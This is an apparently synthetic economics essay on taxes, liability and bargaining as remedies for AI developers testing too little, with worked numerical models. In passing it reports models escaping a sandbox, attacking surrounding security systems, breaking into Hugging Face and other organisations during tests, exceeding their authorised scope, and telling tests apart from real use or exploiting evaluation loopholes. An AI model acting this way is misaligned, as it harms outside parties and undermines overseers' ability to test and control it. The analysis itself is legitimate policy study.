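# Pigouvian and Coasean remedies for too little safety testing by competing AI developers

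## The problem and the two kinds of remedy

Pigouvian and Coasean remedies deal with decisions whose harms fall partly on people who had no say in them. A Pigouvian remedy, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax or subsidy that makes the decision-maker bear the cost of those harms. A Coasean remedy, named after the British economist Ronald Coase, is a bargain in which the affected parties change the decision by paying one another or making binding commitments.

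Pigouvian and Coasean remedies can both apply to how long an AI developer tests a new model before releasing it. The developer pays for the testing and loses sales to rivals during the delay. If the model later causes an accident, rivals and the public bear part of the damage. A developer that considers only its own costs and benefits therefore has reason to under-test, meaning to test less than would be best counting everyone's costs and benefits. Finding out whether real developers under-test, and by how much, requires evidence as well as theory.

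### What testing consists of

Testing is the work a developer does to find dangerous behaviour in a model before its full release. Much of it consists of evaluations, sets of tasks that measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. The testing of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is well documented because the company suspected that the model was unusually good at breaking into computers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that requires the model to write working attacks on known software flaws. The company worried about contamination (the model might have seen those flaws in training), so it built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws discovered more recently in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a hardened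 browser, where it escaped the protective enclosure and ran commands on the host machine.

Other evaluations test whether a model is inclined to do harm, since it may be able to and still not do it. OpenAI gave models very hard cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests with its production safeguards off, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, includes evaluations covering chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the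 developer intended.

In red-teaming, people or other models try to make a new model do what its safeguards forbid, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find. OpenAI keeps the successful tricks ("jailbreaks") from earlier rounds and reruns them on each new model to check that old weaknesses haven't returned.

The last kind of testing is releasing a model to a few users first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got Astra some days before ordinary paying customers. OpenAI also kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Anthropic instead released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and the form for general use has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two.

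### What testing costs

The cost of testing includes staff, computing power and sometimes materials. Microsoft's red team put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 over several weeks, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public documents that the blogger miclchen made with an AI model and spot-checked. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that larger tests now use so much computing power that security benchmarks are becoming prohibitively expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a realistic test of whether a model can find unpublished software flaws would require buying such flaws on the exploit market, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A hundred would cost $5m to $10m.

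For a large developer, the bigger burden is probably delay. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested safeguards. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as miclchen quotes it, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. A developer that follows the code and tests only at the end therefore loses about a month.

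How much a developer loses from a month's delay depends on the advantage of being first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual sources of that advantage: customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to hardware, data and research talent when these are scarce. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also concede that the advantage may be weak or absent in AI. A late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some markets late entrants have done better. If that holds for AI, developers lose little by delaying, and much of the problem goes away.

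A developer's loss from delay has two parts. The first is business stealing, in which a customer buys from a rival instead. The rival gains the sale the developer loses, so this is a private cost to the developer but not a loss to the two firms together. The second part comes from customers who buy from nobody and from idle staff and machines, and no gain to the rival offsets it.

### Who pays for an accident

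A developer bears part of the harm from any accident it causes. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks to harden its systems after agents running one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Accidents can also lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

Rivals can suffer in several ways. A model that can break into well-protected systems can break into a competitor's, either because a criminal asks it to or, as at Hugging Face, without anyone asking. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. Developers partly share that trust, because nervous customers may not distinguish carefully between suppliers. Askell and colleagues add that unsafe products can bring burdensome regulation on a whole industry,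 including its careful firms.

Third-party harm is damage to people other than the developer and its rivals. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Buyers who hear about such faults can refuse to buy, which gives the manufacturer a reason to take care, but pedestrians who might be hit cannot influence the manufacturer this way. Users of AI models are in a weaker position than car buyers because few of them can judge how safe a model is, and people who never use the model have no market influence at all.

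Economists call the harm to rivals and third parties an external cost, meaning a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose decision caused it.

### Pigou's answer: put a price on it

Pigou set out the older remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He compared what an investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society, and collected cases in which the two differ. Factory smoke dirties a town's laundry and buildings, and the factory pays for none of the damage. A landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the neighbour's fields. In other cases, society gains more than the investor does. A lamp at a private door, for example, lights the street for people who do not pay for the oil. Because investors act on their own return, they produce more smoke and put up fewer lamps than would be best for society.

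Pigou wrote that the state can close the gap, most obviously through "bounties and taxes". His examples included special taxes on alcohol and the British petrol duty, whose proceeds went to the roads that motorists wore out. A tax on AI developers would charge them for the risk they place on others, and a bounty would help pay for testing. Where the interests of many people interlock, as in the layout of a town, Pigou thought prices were not enough and wanted an authority with the power to set limits directly.

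Pigou's standard case was harm to people who do not produce the same good, and he treated effects among producers of that good separately. Harm to third parties from an AI accident fits the standard case, but harm to rival developers needs its own analysis. Pigou also denied that a rival's lost sales are a social cost. When railways took traffic from canals, he called it a fallacy to count the canal owners' loss as a social cost, because it was matched by lower prices for the public. A remedy for under-testing should likewise not count sales that move from one developer to another as a social loss.

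### Coase's answer: let the parties bargain

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that the Pigouvian approach starts from the wrong question, which is how to restrain the party that does the harm. Restraint also harms the restrained party, so the right question is which harm is more serious. Making a developer wait protects others from an accident, but the developer loses sales and the public loses the use of the model.

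Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser next to a farmer. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6. The crops are worth $1 a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than the $3 he must pay. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money by keeping it. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so he makes the same decision. The liability rule affects who ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

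This result holds only if the parties know who holds which right and bargaining costs nothing. Nobody can buy or sell a right whose owner is in doubt. Coase himself called costless bargaining very unrealistic, because people have to find one another, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Economists later named the result the Coase theorem, although Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, argues that Coase never meant to state one. On Medema's reading, Coase used costless negotiation as a "convenient fiction" to expose an equally fictional Pigouvian tradition. In practice, Coase advised comparing the costs of bargaining, regulation and doing nothing in each case. He thought regulation was most likely to be the best option where a harm affects many people.

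This suggests that the two kinds of remedy suit different risks. A handful of AI developers could in principle negotiate over the risks they pose to one another, but millions of members of the public cannot take part, and a contract between developers would not necessarily protect them.

### Two developers in numbers

Take two identical developers, each with a new model and each free to choose t, the number of months it tests. All the figures are hypothetical. An untested model has a 10% chance of causing an accident, and testing brings the chance down with diminishing returns:

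p(t) = 10% × e^(−0.5t)

Each month removes about 39% of the risk that remains. The chance is 6.1% after one month, 3.7% after two and 0.5% after six.

An accident costs the developer that released the model $2bn, its rival $1bn and third parties $5bn. Each month of delay costs the developer $40m. Of that, $15m is business stealing, which the rival gains as sales, and the other $25m is a real loss.

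It pays to continue testing as long as another month prevents more expected damage than it costs. The accident probability falls at a rate of 0.05 × e^(−0.5t) per month. Multiply that rate by the cost of an accident, H, and the result is the marginal benefit of testing. The best stopping point is where this equals the marginal cost of a month's delay, c:

0.05 × e^(−0.5t) × H = c

Solving for t gives

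t = 2 × ln(0.05 × H / c)

Everything now depends on which costs go into H and c.

**Private optimum.** The developer weighs its own $2bn loss from an accident against its own $40m monthly cost of testing. The marginal benefit of testing starts at 0.05 × $2bn = $100m a month and shrinks as testing goes on. It falls to $40m when e^(−0.5t) = 0.4, at 1.8 months, leaving an accident risk of 4%. The rival's choice doesn't affect this calculation, so each developer stops at 1.8 months.

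**Joint optimum.** A single owner of both firms would count $3bn of accident costs and ignore the $15m of business stealing, which only moves money between its two firms. The marginal benefit of testing now starts at $150m and has to fall to $25m, so e^(−0.5t) = 1/6 and t = 3.6 months. The risk is then 1.7%.

Counting harm to third parties raises the cost of an accident to $8bn, while a month's delay still costs $25m. The marginal benefit of testing starts at $400m a month and falls to $25m when e^(−0.5t) = 1/16, so the socially optimal testing time is t = 5.5 months. The remaining risk of an accident is 0.6%.

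| | Months of testing | Accident risk | Expected cost to the two developers | Expected cost to third parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private optimum | 1.8 | 4.0% | $166m | $200m | $366m |
| Joint optimum | 3.6 | 1.7% | $140m | $83m | $223m |
| Social optimum | 5.5 | 0.6% | $157m | $31m | $189m |

The costs in the table are per model released, and include both delay and accidents. (The last row adds up to $189m before rounding.)

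The private and social optima lie 3.7 months apart, and the formula shows where those months come from. Business stealing accounts for 0.9 of them in any order. The two harms add up inside H, so the share of each depends on which one enters first: third-party harm would add 2.5 months if it came before rival harm, which would then add only 0.3. Starting from the private optimum and passing through the joint one, the steps are:

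- Rival harm raises H from $2bn to $3bn and adds 0.8 months.
- Business stealing, once removed, lowers c from $40m to $25m and adds 0.9 months.
- Third-party harm raises H from $3bn to $8bn and adds 2.0 months.

The gap between the private and the joint optimum has two causes of nearly equal size, and making developers pay only for rival harm would close less than half of it. The gap between the joint and the social optimum comes entirely from third-party harm, so it would remain even if the developers cooperated perfectly.

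In the table, the two developers' combined expected costs are lower at the social optimum ($157m) than when each follows its own interest ($166m). But neither would move there alone, because a developer that increased its testing from 1.8 to 3.6 months by itself would raise its own expected costs by about $23m, while its rival would get the benefit.

### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is probably what users gain from an earlier release. If a month's delay cost users $42m, the social optimum would drop to 3.6 months, the same as the joint optimum. At $135m a month, it would drop to 1.8 months, and the developers' own choice would be socially optimal. Users lose less when a rival already offers a similar model, so the figure depends on how far ahead of its rivals the delayed model is.

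The private cost of delay also depends on the size of a developer's lead, which a flat $40m a month leaves out. A developer whose rival is about to launch has much more to lose by waiting. If its private cost of delay doubled to $80m a month, it would test for about two weeks. A developer with a long lead can wait longer, and Askell and colleagues note that the front-runner in a continuing race has less reason to trade safety for speed as the gap behind it widens.

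The curve p(t) assumes that enough testing finds nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so some dangers may survive any amount of testing. If testing could not remove 2 percentage points of the original 10%, all three optima would fall by about 0.4 months and the gaps between them would stay the same. The example also leaves out accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, concludes from such risks that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training.

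The example fits irreversible harm worst. In the formula, every tenfold increase in the total cost of an accident adds 4.6 months to the socially optimal testing time, so an $80bn accident would justify about ten months of testing. But this calculation only works if someone can put a price on the damage and the survivors can pay it and carry on. Askell and colleagues instead make a very low risk of irreversible catastrophe a condition of responsible development. Under that condition, a developer that cannot get the risk that low has to withhold the model, whatever a month of delay costs.

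## Establishing that developers test too little

In the example, we know the costs and can calculate that developers test too little. With a real developer, outsiders see the release date and perhaps a description of the tests. A release after 1.8 months could be much too early or about right, depending on costs that nobody outside the company has measured.

### What another month would do for everyone else

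If a developer tests until further testing would no longer benefit it, testing slightly longer would leave it about as well off. Whether it stopped too early therefore depends only on how the extra testing would affect other people.

At the private optimum in the example, more testing cuts the accident risk at a rate of 2 percentage points a month (0.05 × 0.4). For everyone else, this is worth:

| Channel | Calculation | Value of longer testing, per month |
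|---|---|---|
| Rival harm | 0.02 × $1bn | $20m |
| Business stealing | sales that move to the rival | $15m |
| Third-party harm | 0.02 × $5bn | $100m |

The total is $135m a month. The developer tests too little if users would lose less than that by waiting for the model, and too much if they would lose more.

The three channels need separate estimates because they respond to different remedies. Developers could negotiate or sue over rival harm, whereas third-party harm needs a government charge or requirement. Charging for accidents does not remove business stealing, which isn't accident damage. A developer that had to pay the full $8bn for an accident, but still lost $15m a month to its rival, would stop testing at 4.6 months, short of the social optimum of 5.5. A common rule works better against business stealing because neither developer takes the other's customers if both have to wait.

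Each channel should also produce its own evidence. If a developer launches late and its customers go to a rival instead of waiting, that would suggest business stealing. It would also be good evidence of business stealing if developers shortened their tests whenever a rival announced a launch. Rival harm would appear in competitors' repair bills and in orders they lost after someone else's accident. Third-party harm is the hardest to estimate, because the largest losses may not have happened yet.

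### When competition hurries a release, and when it delays one

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models how competition changes release dates. Two identical firms each have an AI model that may be unsafe, and each decides whether to release it now or in a second period. Releasing a model reveals whether it is safe, because an unsafe one causes an accident at once. Everybody learns of the accident, and the firm withdraws the model. If a firm waits, it tests its model in the meantime. The test never flags a safe model, but it may miss an unsafe one.

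The model also assumes that the firms' risks are correlated because developers build on similar methods, so an accident at one firm is evidence that the other's AI model may be unsafe too. It also includes a first-mover advantage, in which a firm that released a safe AI model in the first period keeps a share k of the market, more than half, when its rival enters in the second.

Suppose the test is perfect. The following numbers are close to the running example: each model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, an accident costs the firm that caused it $2bn, a safe model earns a sole seller $200m per period, and both periods count equally. A firm that releases alone and untested expects to lose money in the first period:

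0.9 × $200m − 0.1 × $2bn = −$20m

A single owner of both firms would therefore wait and test. A competing firm also considers what a head start is worth in the second period. The head start only matters if both models turn out to be safe, which has a probability of 0.81 when the risks are independent. Its value is

0.81 × (k − 0.5) × $200m

If the first firm keeps 70% of the market, its head start is worth $32m, more than the $20m loss. Each firm then releases without testing, whatever the other does. Neither gets a head start, and together they are $20m worse off than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

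At a market share of 60%, the head start is worth only $16m, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the rival waits, waiting is best. If the rival releases, a firm that also releases splits both the market and the expected loss with its rival, so releasing costs it $10m and is profitable. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to fear of missing out. At 55%, the head start is worth $8m, and both firms wait.

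Correlated risks make a race more likely. If the two models are either both safe or both unsafe, the probability that both are safe rises from 0.81 to 0.9. A firm with a safe model is then more likely to face a rival with one too, so reaching the market first is worth more. At a market share of 62%, this makes a possible race certain.

Imperfect tests can cause the opposite error. Keep the other numbers, but let the risks be perfectly correlated, let the test catch 93% of unsafe models, and let the first firm keep only 52% of the market. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give each firm these expected profits over the two periods:

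| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $80m | $74m |
| Wait and test | $86m | $76m |

The firms would each earn more if both released now ($80m) than if both waited ($76m), because a release reveals for certain what the test can miss. But each firm does better by letting the other go first and learning from its experience, so both wait. Choi and colleagues call this error insufficient entry. The firms lose by it, but the public, which bears most of the damage from an accident, may benefit from the delay.

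Choi and colleagues also analyze the general case, with imperfect tests and partly correlated risks, assuming an accident costs the firm one period's profit. As the chance that a model is unsafe rises from 50%, firms stop racing and instead wait for one another, and above about 73% no firm releases early, with or without competition. Better tests don't steadily reduce either racing or excessive waiting. So a regulator who sees firms releasing slowly cannot conclude that they are being careful, and better tests alone may not stop a race.

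### How much of the harm a developer should bear

To bring in the public, Choi and colleagues start with a single firm. Let D be society's whole loss from an accident and L the part the firm has to pay. Let B be the firm's profit from a safe model and C the benefit to its users. The firm chooses the socially best release date exactly when

(D − L) / L = C / B

A firm's liability should cover the same share of the harm its model causes as the share of the model's benefits it keeps as profit. A firm that keeps a quarter of the benefits should bear a quarter of the harm. If it had to bear all the harm, it would release the model too late, because it would still receive only part of the benefits.

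The running example follows the same rule. Third parties bear $5bn of the cost of an accident, and the two developers together bear $3bn. The developers' joint optimum matched the social optimum when a month's delay cost users $42m and the developers $25m, also a ratio of about 5 to 3.

With two firms, this condition aligns their joint interest with society's, but it does not stop them from racing each other. To address this racing, Choi and colleagues recommend reducing first-mover advantages and making AI systems less alike. Governments could support open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or give academic researchers more computing power and data. Choi and colleagues accept direct regulation where such measures are too weak.

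This model leaves out rival harm, since a firm whose rival has an accident suffers no damage and may gain the whole market. It also assumes that firms can't spend money to make their AI models safer, and that withdrawing an unsafe model ends the harm. The last assumption seems doubtful if the model's weights have been copied or an attack has already spread.

### More competitors and more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a longer race in which rival harm is central. Firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed,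 and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

In this model a catastrophe hits every firm, whoever caused it. This can keep firms in the race even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the model's authors work, explains that a firm that drops out is still exposed to its rivals' accidents, while one that stays in at least has a chance of winning. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms race despite the negative expected value when the market is above a critical size. Below that size, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI.

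The same cutoff determines whether giving every firm more resources raises or lowers the risk. More resources always bring AGI closer. When there are few firms, they can also lower the risk, because each firm can pursue both safety and speed, but when there are many, they raise it. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market and increase it in a concentrated one. Nobody has shown which side of the cutoff today's industry is on. Counting the leading developers would not settle this, because the cutoff also depends on how much they expect to win or lose.

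Advice drawn from the two models can conflict. Supporting open-weight AI models weakens the first-mover advantage that drives the race in Choi and colleagues' model. It may also bring in more competitors, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect to make a race riskier. Whoever designs a remedy needs to know which effect is larger, but neither model quantifies the effects for the real industry.

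### People and language models in a race

Both models assume that firms calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them, and 340 people finished. Each player represented a company and in every round chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more right away. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players shared it.

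A player who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything after winning or tying. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Over a game of average length, two players who always choose Safe can expect to earn 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each under the 10% cap, 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap.

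Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, but the two groups' choices were almost identical. The 10% version, which the researchers added later, probably produced more Unsafe play, by about a third of a standard deviation. The signs of the test statistics support this reading, although a figure caption in the paper states the opposite. A higher private risk therefore made at most a small difference, and no detectable one once the risk was already large.

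The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last move. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further behind were estimated to be less likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data afterwards and caution against interpreting them as causal.

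The experiment has a larger gap as evidence of under-testing, because Unsafe players' accidents hurt nobody else. Those players could beat their opponents to the prize, so the experiment includes business stealing but no harm to rivals or third parties. Every participant also had a competitor, and without a group that played alone, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition.

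Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time. The risk cap was the best predictor of choices for two of the Gemini models, but not for people. In races with three to five players, Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors.

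Treating these models as stand-ins for company directors would be rash. Pham and colleagues also audited a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to see whether it understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it could reconstruct the state of the race in only 37% of cases and calculate an expected payoff in 17%. Models can evidently produce plausible moves without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues present their behavioural results as exploratory.

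### Testing times and safety spending

Few figures on testing time are public. The several weeks of testing reported for GPT-5 and for Astra don't look obviously short compared with the EU code's 20 business days. But testing time is a poor measure of how much risk the testing removed, because seventy experts can do more in a week than seven can, and some of the work may overlap with training.

The quality of the tests matters too. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models exploit loopholes in evaluations. Suppose that testing in the example removed risk only half as fast, with 0.25 in place of 0.5 in the exponent. The formula for the best testing time becomes

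t = 4 × ln(0.025 × H / c)

The private optimum then drops from 1.8 months to 0.9, because testing is a worse investment for the developer. The social optimum rises from 5.5 months to 8.3, because so much risk remains. The gap between the two optima therefore doubles, and a developer might shorten its tests without becoming more reckless.

Spending looks like a more direct measure, though the result depends on how companies classify their costs. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say AI companies invest "tens to hundreds of times" as much in making their systems powerful as in making them safe. But training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a company can book the cost as either kind of investment. It may likewise record computing power used for evaluations as research, safety or product development.

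Even an exact ratio of building costs to testing costs would not show that developers test too little. Suppose the model in the example cost $5bn to build. At $25m a month, leaving out business stealing, 1.8 months of testing would cost about $46m and 5.5 months would cost $139m. The ratio would be 109 to 1 at the private optimum and 36 to 1 at the social optimum, both within the range "tens to hundreds".

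A better benchmark is the value of reducing the risk. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at around $10m, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If AI poses a risk of that size, far more spending on safety could be justified, provided that the money reduces the risk, which is hard to check. Whether a hundred-to-one ratio is reasonable depends on whether another $100m would halve the risk or achieve almost nothing.

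### Pauses and restricted releases

Developers have also held back when no law obliged them to. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks that year for managing the risks of their most capable models. In 2026, OpenAI restricted Astra's cybersecurity functions and paused some training. It also dropped a planned October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

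This is good evidence against the claim that developers ignore safety, but weaker evidence that they test enough. The developer in the example cares only about itself and still tests for 1.8 months, because an accident would cost it $2bn. A pause after an incident could mean that the company's earlier precautions were too weak even by its own standards, or that the company learned something it could not have known before.

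Developers' calls for regulation are similarly ambiguous. Firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model can gain from common constraints, which reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita's conclusion that such calls "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint". The calls do suggest that developers see the competition as harmful to themselves, which fits the business-stealing channel.

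### Accidents at other firms

The clearest damage to outside firms came from tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Hugging Face supplies the whole industry and is not primarily a rival of OpenAI, so its losses are mostly third-party harm in the example's terms.

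These incidents prove that external costs exist, and they suggest that developers spent too little on isolating their tests. They do not show that testing was too short, because the damage happened during testing and more months of the same work would have meant more exposure. If every month of testing carried a 0.1% chance of an $8bn accident, each month would add $8m to the expected cost to society, and the social optimum in the example would fall from 5.5 months to 5.0.

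Accidents after release would be more relevant, but they are rare, so evidence accumulates slowly. Over 20 releases, the chance of at least one accident is 56% if developers stop testing at the private optimum and 12% if they stop at the social one. A single accident should make an observer considerably more suspicious, though it could also happen to developers who test for the right amount of time. Twenty releases without an accident would be only modestly reassuring. Developers also choose to some extent what they disclose, so a company that looks hard for its own accidents may seem more dangerous than one that doesn't.

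An official investigation does not establish that developers test too little, either. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has been examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

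More convincing evidence would link testing time to what the tests find. An auditor could take the serious flaws discovered in the months after a release and estimate how many another month of testing would have caught. Comparing these estimates across developers, and between releases with and without a rival close behind, would show both the benefit of longer testing and the effect of competition.

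### The costs of waiting

Establishing that developers test too little also requires counting what people lose while a model stays in testing. General-purpose AI already has uses in healthcare, research and education, and a month's delay postpones whatever the new model would add. The new model may also be safer than the one it replaces. While OpenAI was testing Astra, customers kept using GPT-5.6 Sol, which attacked security systems in tests where Astra did not. But Astra could do more damage if someone got past its safeguards, so the comparison needs to include both each model's tendency to cause harm and its capacity to do so.

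Policymakers deciding when to require more testing face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". They can entrench rules that do not work by acting too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting for conclusive data. A fixed testing period could become one of these ineffective rules if developers treated it as a formality.

Delaying release to test can even increase the harm. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm withdraws its AI model after an early accident, whereas a flaw that testing misses causes an accident in the second period. Suppose the second period counts twice as much as the first, and each firm's test catches half of all unsafe AI models. If both firms' AI models are unsafe, the chance that at least one passes is 75%. Waiting then replaces a certain loss now with a 75% chance of a loss that counts twice as much, so the expected harm is 1.5 times as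 large. But if the periods count equally and an accident would be very harmful, society is better off if both firms wait.

The argument for early release depends on being able to undo the damage. Choi and colleagues cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that the case for delaying AI depends on how people learn about its harms and whether those harms are reversible. Releasing a model to a few users first can provide some of the information a full release would while exposing fewer people, but a small group may never try the uses that turn out to be dangerous.

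## Charging developers for the risk: taxes, liability and insurance

If developers test too little because others bear most of the harm, a government can make them pay for that harm. Developers pay an ex-post charge after an accident, as a tax or through the courts, and it equals the harm the accident did to others. They pay an ex-ante charge before or at release, and it equals the harm the regulator expects.

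### Setting the charge

An accident in the running example costs the rival $1bn and third parties $5bn, so the ex-post charge is $6bn. (Finding such a figure for a real model is a problem of its own.) Together with its own $2bn loss, the developer now stands to lose $8bn, and its best testing time becomes

t = 2 × ln(0.05 × $8bn / $40m) = 2 × ln 10 = 4.6 months

That is still short of the social optimum of 5.5 months, because the charge raises H but leaves the $15m of business stealing in c. The shortfall remains even though both developers face the same charge, test for 4.6 months and end up taking none of each other's customers. Each developer decides alone and would lose $15m by testing a month longer than planned.

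A larger charge could make up for this. To reach 5.5 months, the ratio inside the logarithm has to be 16:

0.05 × H / $40m = 16, so H = $12.8bn

Subtracting the developer's own $2bn leaves a charge of $10.8bn, or 80% more than the harm to others. With 5.5 months of testing, the developer would expect to pay $68m per model for $38m of expected harm to others, which might lead it to abandon models that are worth releasing. The alternatives are to keep the charge at $6bn and pay developers $15m for each month of testing, or to set a minimum testing time for both developers.

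The 0.9-month gap adds little to the expected cost of delay and accidents to everyone. With a $6bn charge, that cost is $195m per model, compared with $366m without a charge and $189m at the social optimum. Close to the optimum, another month of testing costs nearly as much as it saves, so a remedy that moves developers most of the way there achieves almost all of the benefit.

An ex-ante charge gives the same incentive if it falls as testing reduces the risk. The regulator multiplies the remaining risk by $6bn, so a developer that stops testing after 1.8 months pays $240m and one that stops after 4.6 months pays $60m. A flat release fee would raise money without lengthening testing, because the developer would pay the same whenever it stopped.

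Courts can charge developers after an accident by holding them liable. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any accident its model causes, however careful it was, and has the same incentive as under a $6bn tax. (A government that also levies the tax should deduct the damages, or the developer pays twice.) Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it tested less than the court thinks it should have. Suppose the courts require 5.5 months of testing. Complying costs the developer $234m, of which $222m is for the delay and $12m is its own expected accident losses. Its cheapest way to fall short is to stop at 4.6 months, which costs $264m including expected damages. So it complies, despite the sales it could lose to its rival. But the courts have to know that 5.5 months is the right standard, whereas under strict liability the developer works that out itself.

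### How many people should try a model first

Charges also affect how widely a developer releases a model before it knows how harmful the model is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyzes this choice for a single developer over two periods. In the first period, the developer decides how many people get the model. Each user causes some expected harm to everyone else, but a larger group is more likely to reveal how harmful the model is. In the second, the developer either sells the model to the whole population or withdraws it. The paper calls a limited first release a beta test.

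If the developer expects to profit from each user even after its own share of the harm, it skips the test and sells to everyone. Otherwise it tests on μ people, where

μ = κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1 / (1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ. Here N is the population, κ is the number of testers that guarantees an informative result, and α, which is below 1, describes how the chance of such a result grows with the size of the test. Λ compares what the developer gains from the information with what it pays for it:

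Λ = β / (1 − β) × (expected gain per person in the second period / expected loss per tester in the first)

β is the weight on the second period. A planner who cares about everyone uses the same formula but includes the harm to the whole population, which raises the harm counted for each tester and lowers the value of the information. The planner therefore has a smaller Λ and runs a smaller test.

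Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the model is worth $10 per period to each user, and the developer charges exactly that. There is a 20% chance that the model is harmful, in which case each user causes $300 of harm. The developer bears a quarter of it, the same share as in the running example. An informative test settles whether the model is harmful, the two periods count equally, α is 0.5, and κ is the whole population. The formula then simplifies to

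μ / N = (Λ / 2)²

The developer earns $10 per tester but expects to lose $15 from harm to itself, a net loss of $5. There is an 80% chance of a good result, which would let it earn $10 from everyone later, so the information is worth up to $8 per person. Λ is therefore 8/5, and the developer tests on 64% of the population. The planner counts all $60 of expected harm per tester, so the net loss is $50, Λ is 8/50, and the planner tests on 0.64% of the population.

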